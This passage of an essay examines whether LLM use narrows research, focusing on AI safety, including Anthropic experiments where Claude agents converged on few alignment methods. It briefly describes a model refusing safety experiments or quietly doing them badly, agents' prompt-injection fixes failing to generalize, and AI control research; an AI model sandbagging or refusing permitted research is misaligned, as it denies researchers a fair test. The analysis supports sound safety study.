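Evidence on what LLM users read is more encouraging than Evans's findings about online journals. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the preprints that people opened from Bing before and after this change, with Google visitors as a control group. Bing users began to open books at a 26% higher rate, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations. Because Microsoft chose the date, this is better evidence of an effect than comparing people who chose to use LLMs with people who didn't. However, the chatbot may also have attracted different kinds of users to Bing.

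The citations in LLM adopters' papers also shifted towards newer work, as researchers' citations did in Evans's study, but not towards the works that everyone else was citing.

Kusumegi and colleagues did not measure the topics of the adopters' own papers, and wider reading does not necessarily lead to more varied research. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) found that the topics of papers have become more concentrated while the range of knowledge they cite has stayed wider. An LLM might also send thousands of users to the same obscure book, so their reading would overlap more even as each of them read more widely.

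LLM adopters also published 36% to 60% more on average, depending on the archive. If Chu and Evans are right about large fields, the extra papers could make it harder for new ideas to get noticed, even though adopters read more widely. The data end in June 2024, too early to show which effect is stronger.

### The mathematics problems of autumn 2026

None of these studies covers mathematics in autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported. The model had worked through about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. By early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

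These results show how many existing questions AI can answer. They are weak evidence of how varied the next questions from mathematicians or models will be, because the problems were already on the list. A count of topics could even make mathematics look more diverse, since the 722 manuscripts would cover as many areas as the list did, although no one had posed a new question.

AI could widen or narrow the range of questions mathematicians ask in the future. Mathematicians who no longer need to spend years on a famous conjecture may turn to problems that nobody has stated yet. They may also come to prefer questions that a model can work on and a computer can check, and neglect the slower work of finding new definitions. Researchers could test this by collecting the open problems that mathematicians pose in 2027 and 2028, sorting them by area and kind, and comparing them with those posed before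 2026.

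## Is AI safety research at particular risk of narrowing?

AI safety has more reason than most fields to worry about narrowing, but nobody has measured whether its hypotheses have become less varied. The most direct evidence comes from two Anthropic experiments in which AI agents did safety research. The agents tended to settle on a few kinds of method, and in the first experiment, a team that did so got worse results than a team whose methods stayed varied.

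AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm that nobody intended. Much of it concerns alignment, or getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Researchers study how models work inside, train them to be honest, attack them to find weaknesses, and look for ways to supervise models that may become more capable than their supervisors. A smaller group works on theory, such as what it would take for an AI to accept correction. Some people also count policy work and the prevention of misuse as AI safety research.

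### Where the effort goes

AI safety papers made up 0.3% of the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, according to a count in which an LLM classified 55,794 papers by title and abstract. It sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 areas.

| Area | What researchers do | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a model's internals produce its behaviour | 28.2% |
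| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find faults | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other defences around models | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise models whose work is hard for people to check | 7.0% |
| Eleven other areas | | 11.5% |

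The normalized entropy of these papers is 0.73, equivalent to an even spread across about eight areas. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023, and areas such as monitoring and the study of deceptive models grew from almost nothing.

Conferences give an incomplete picture, because much safety research appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts. The count includes only nine papers on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which also covers preprints and forum posts, lists 22 works on control from about a year. Its longest lists contain 57 attacks on current models and 44 works on sparse coding, an interpretability technique. It lists ten works on agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems. The reviewers admit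 that they mostly capture work that is easy to write up, and one commenter found three titles in one section that an LLM seemed to have invented.

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice the estimate for 2022. The three largest groups in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* are LLM safety, interpretability and a mixed category of mostly experimental work. The total depends on who counts as a safety researcher. The *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 people work on a single activity, adjusting models' outputs through further training, which most large AI companies do as part of making a product.

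Philanthropic funding is much more concentrated than the topics. Safety papers at the three conferences credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) 120 times and the next philanthropic funder ten times. But most of the papers do not come from the dedicated safety community. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had a confirmed link to a known safety organization or funder. Across all years, Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51.

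### Older worries about sameness

People in AI safety worried about the field's lack of variety before they had LLMs to help them. In an older debate on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, one contributor argued that newcomers had to accept all of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing before anyone would take them seriously. People who learn a subject from the same few texts are more likely to make the same mistakes. The contributor's example was Ben Garfinkel's criticism that classic arguments for a sudden leap in AI confused a leap to human-level AI with a leap from there to superintelligence.

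Others disagreed. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI replied that they had entered the field before reading Bostrom and despite disliking the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. Another commenter pointed out that many prominent researchers, such as Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, accepted only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote. The original contributor conceded that most sciences do well by building on a shared foundation, but thought AI safety was too young and too hard to test for that. The debate rested on personal impressions. The field has since grown outside its original community, which should have made the concern less serious if the new authors bring different assumptions.

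A more recent argument, from a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, is that company work draws people away from theory. As models improve, companies hire more safety researchers to work on products. The work is interesting and useful, so fewer people are left to ask speculative questions, such as whether an AI that accepts correction is even the right goal. Only 27 of the 2,328 conference papers are about agent foundations, which fits this argument. But the number could also be low because theorists often publish on forums, or because experimental work is more likely to be accepted at machine learning conferences. Tracking researchers' careers would show whether companies are drawing them away from theory.

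### Nine AI agents and one alignment problem

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes and runs experiments on an alignment problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine such agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

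In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak teacher labelled the examples, often wrongly, and the agents looked for ways to train the strong student well anyway. The score was the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}} .$$

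If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared their findings and code. In one team, each agent started with a different research direction. The directions were "very ambiguous and short", according to a passage quoted in Import AI (2026). For example, one agent might try interpretability tools while another reweighted the training data. A second team of nine started without separate directions.

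Wen and colleagues tracked the variety of ideas by having Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (teaching a model with its own predictions) or data filtering. At each step, they calculated the entropy of how the agents were distributed across these families, measured in bits and not scaled to a maximum of 1.

Nine agents in nine different families would score 3.17 bits. If six worked on self-training and the other three each worked on a different family, the score would be 1.45 bits. If all nine worked on self-training, it would be 0.

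The agents without separate directions soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, which Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse. The agents with different directions stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the result for the team without separate directions at slightly under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline of 0.23. The baseline came from two researchers who spent seven days tuning four existing methods.

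This is the clearest sign that a loss of variety can hurt safety research, but it comes from only one team of each kind. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the entropy by resampling individual agents, which treats them as independent. But the agents read one another's findings, so a single early discovery could have sent a whole team the same way. The agents with different directions also started in different families by design, so only the fact that they stayed apart is informative.

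People supplied the directions that kept the agents working on different ideas. When Wen and colleagues instead had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was heavily skewed towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. These preliminary tests suggest that a few vague words from a person can add variety that an LLM does not easily produce on its own.

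A high score on one dataset also may not carry over to other settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and when Anthropic tried a method from the study on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

### Ten alignment failures, each with a favourite method

Anthropic measured variety in more detail in an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a revised version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training).

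Other agents first surveyed the literature for the whole team. Each of the five then proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted the result on a shared leaderboard, repeating this for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, averaged over several benchmarks. The averaging gave zero to any method that did not improve every benchmark.

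Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison.

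The agents' methods varied little. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe each fault as a "method monoculture" and attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. The most common method differed between faults, though, and for two of them the agents switched when another method worked better. The categories are also broad, so two methods in the same category could use quite different data.

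Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether human ideas would widen the search by running three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each. Each team of five agents started with no human ideas, one shared idea, or five different ideas. Teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally common families, compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 families) for teams with a shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits (1.3 families), and the human ideas had not improved their scores.

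This differs from the result in April, when different starting directions kept the agents on different approaches. The models, problems and instructions had all changed by August, when the agents received a complete human proposal and could abandon it after a fair try if something else clearly worked better. The August comparison used seven runs of each kind instead of one, so it is better evidence of what happens when agents can see which methods are working best. Its result fits Zollman's simulations, in which researchers who see all of one another's results soon give up the alternatives.

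Sharing findings also had benefits. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner stopped the agents working on sycophancy from reading one another's, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the gap, although the researchers ran each version only once.

It is less clear whether the convergence did any harm. Across the ten faults, variety stayed roughly level or fell slightly while scores kept rising. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner take as a sign that exploration was productive. But easy improvements come first in almost any search, whether or not it is varied.

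Two more runs tested the value of unusual methods by accepting only proposals that an LLM judge found surprising. The best score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the surprising method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The filter also raised novelty ratings, but this was partly to be expected because LLM judges gave those ratings too. Several surprising methods could also all be surprising in the same way.

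The study rated the novelty of each human and AI idea, but did not compare how varied the two sets were. Researchers may also converge on similar ideas when they use the same benchmarks and read the same literature. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

### Why the risk may be higher than in other fields

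In AI safety, the same family of models can be the subject of an experiment, the researcher and the critic. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code and sorted the methods into families. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 also chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that training on that data closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

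If an LLM is wrong about mites, a honeybee researcher can discover the error by observing the bees. If Claude models shared a blind spot about some kind of deception, however, the agent might never propose a remedy for it, the model in training might keep the fault, and an AI judge might overlook it. The study did not test this possibility. Including people or models from other developers at each stage would reduce the risk, although models from different companies also tend to have similar ideas.

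Automation also favours problems with a clear score. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because a single number measures success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems are less neat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. If agents cut the work in a benchmark study to a tenth but don't reduce the work in theory, researchers who need publications will have more reason to choose benchmarks, and fewer people will work on theoretical questions even though those questions are no less important.

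Even where a benchmark exists, it can be a poor substitute for the problem. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Their method closed 71% of the gap on the single benchmark they used. When tested on two related benchmarks the agents had not seen, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. A field that measured its progress this way could repeatedly mistake gains on one benchmark for progress on the problem.

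The LessWrong post about company work similarly argues that researchers who depend on coding agents every day will tend to do what the agents do well, because anything else feels slow. If the agents also favour one theory of how neural networks represent concepts, that theory may become everybody's starting assumption without anyone having argued for it.

Models could also help less with some kinds of safety research than with others. Some safety experiments require researchers to do things that look harmful, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring. A model trained to avoid harm might refuse such a task, or do it badly without any warning in its output.

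If AI models help more with some safety topics than others, they could change what researchers study. A researcher who delegates an experiment to a model and gets a poor result may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it. If this happened more often to experiments on evading monitors than to those on interpretability, work would shift towards interpretability even if both sets of ideas were equally good. This is an inference that the Anthropic studies did not test. A refusal would distort the choice of topics less than hidden poor work, because the researcher would know that the idea had not had a fair test.

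Peer review may add to the pressure, since much safety research goes through the machine learning conferences where reviewers' criticisms have become more alike.

### Why automation could widen the field

Wen and colleagues say they are building automated researchers because AI safety has "far more exciting research directions than researchers". They hope agents will take over well-defined problems and free people to work on vaguer, riskier ones. Human research could then cover a wider range of ideas, even if the agents' work is narrow.

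This is plausible. An agent in the April study cost about $22 an hour, including computing. The field has roughly 600 technical researchers, and many directions have only a handful of people or none, so even a repetitive assistant could let somebody try an idea that would otherwise go untried for years. In the earlier six-researcher example, most of the gain came from the first person to try the neglected method.

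Cheap experiments can also correct researchers' prejudices. Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One approach kept the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data, and reached a PGR of 0.75. A supervisor with limited staff might never have approved it. The agents also keep records of failed attempts, which scientists seldom publish, so later researchers can see which directions have been fairly tested.

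Progress on measurable problems might eventually help with those that are hard to measure. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on methods for evaluating AI research, including research that nobody can score today. If that work succeeds, problems with a clear score would have less of an advantage.

All of this depends on what researchers do with the time they save. They could use agents to explore neglected directions, or to produce many more papers on already popular topics such as sycophancy benchmarks. Neither Anthropic study tracked whether the human researchers moved to riskier questions.

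### A forum complaint and the forums' rules

One practitioner has described on the EA Forum how an LLM can narrow a project at the start. The writer went to a day of planning for a joint AI safety grant proposal expecting to brainstorm, but the lead author opened with ten ideas from ChatGPT and asked the group to develop them. People who suggested other ideas were told that the ideas were already settled. The final document was almost identical to ChatGPT's first answer, and the project received funding.

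The writer considered the ideas clichéd and about six years out of date, and claims that original proposals have declined sharply and that many now repeat familiar themes such as transparency and fairness. This is one person's testimony, with no count of proposals before and after LLMs. But it illustrates how ten people can end up with one LLM's ideas even if only one of them consults it.

Forums matter in AI safety because researchers often publish there first. LessWrong used to tell authors to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, include only what they had verified, and avoid an AI assistant's typical style. LessWrong says the last condition amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. Since a 2026 policy update, LessWrong has required authors to put AI-written text in labelled sections,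 according to the EA Forum's comparison of the two sites' policies. The Alignment Forum, a more selective site connected to LessWrong, does not appear to have separate rules.

The EA Forum first relied on authors to disclose LLM use. Some disclosed it when they didn't need to, while others posted generated text and claimed they had edited it substantially. Since July 2026, the forum has been trying automatic labels based on scores from Pangram's detector (EA Forum, 2026).

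These rules mainly concern who wrote the words. LessWrong would require a label if an LLM wrote up an author's original idea, but not if the author took a hypothesis from a chatbot and wrote it up unaided. One LessWrong moderator comes closer to addressing the ideas themselves, and worries less about who wrote a statement than about whether anyone vouches that it is interesting and worth adding to the discussion.

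### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have measured the diversity of hypotheses in AI safety over time. The conference count tracks topics, which have if anything become more varied as new areas have appeared. But the count would be the same whether the 657 interpretability papers tested 600 different hypotheses or 60. The two Anthropic studies measured the variety of agents' methods over hours or days, on problems that people had chosen.

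The data already exist for a first attempt at measuring any narrowing. Researchers could use the test suggested earlier for papers in general, counting the distinct claims in each year's safety papers after putting them in a common format. They could include forum posts to avoid missing theory. Comparing areas where agents already do much of the work with areas where they do little would help separate the effect of LLMs from that of the field's rapid growth. Authors would also need to disclose where their ideas came from, which is not part of the forums' rules on AI-written text.
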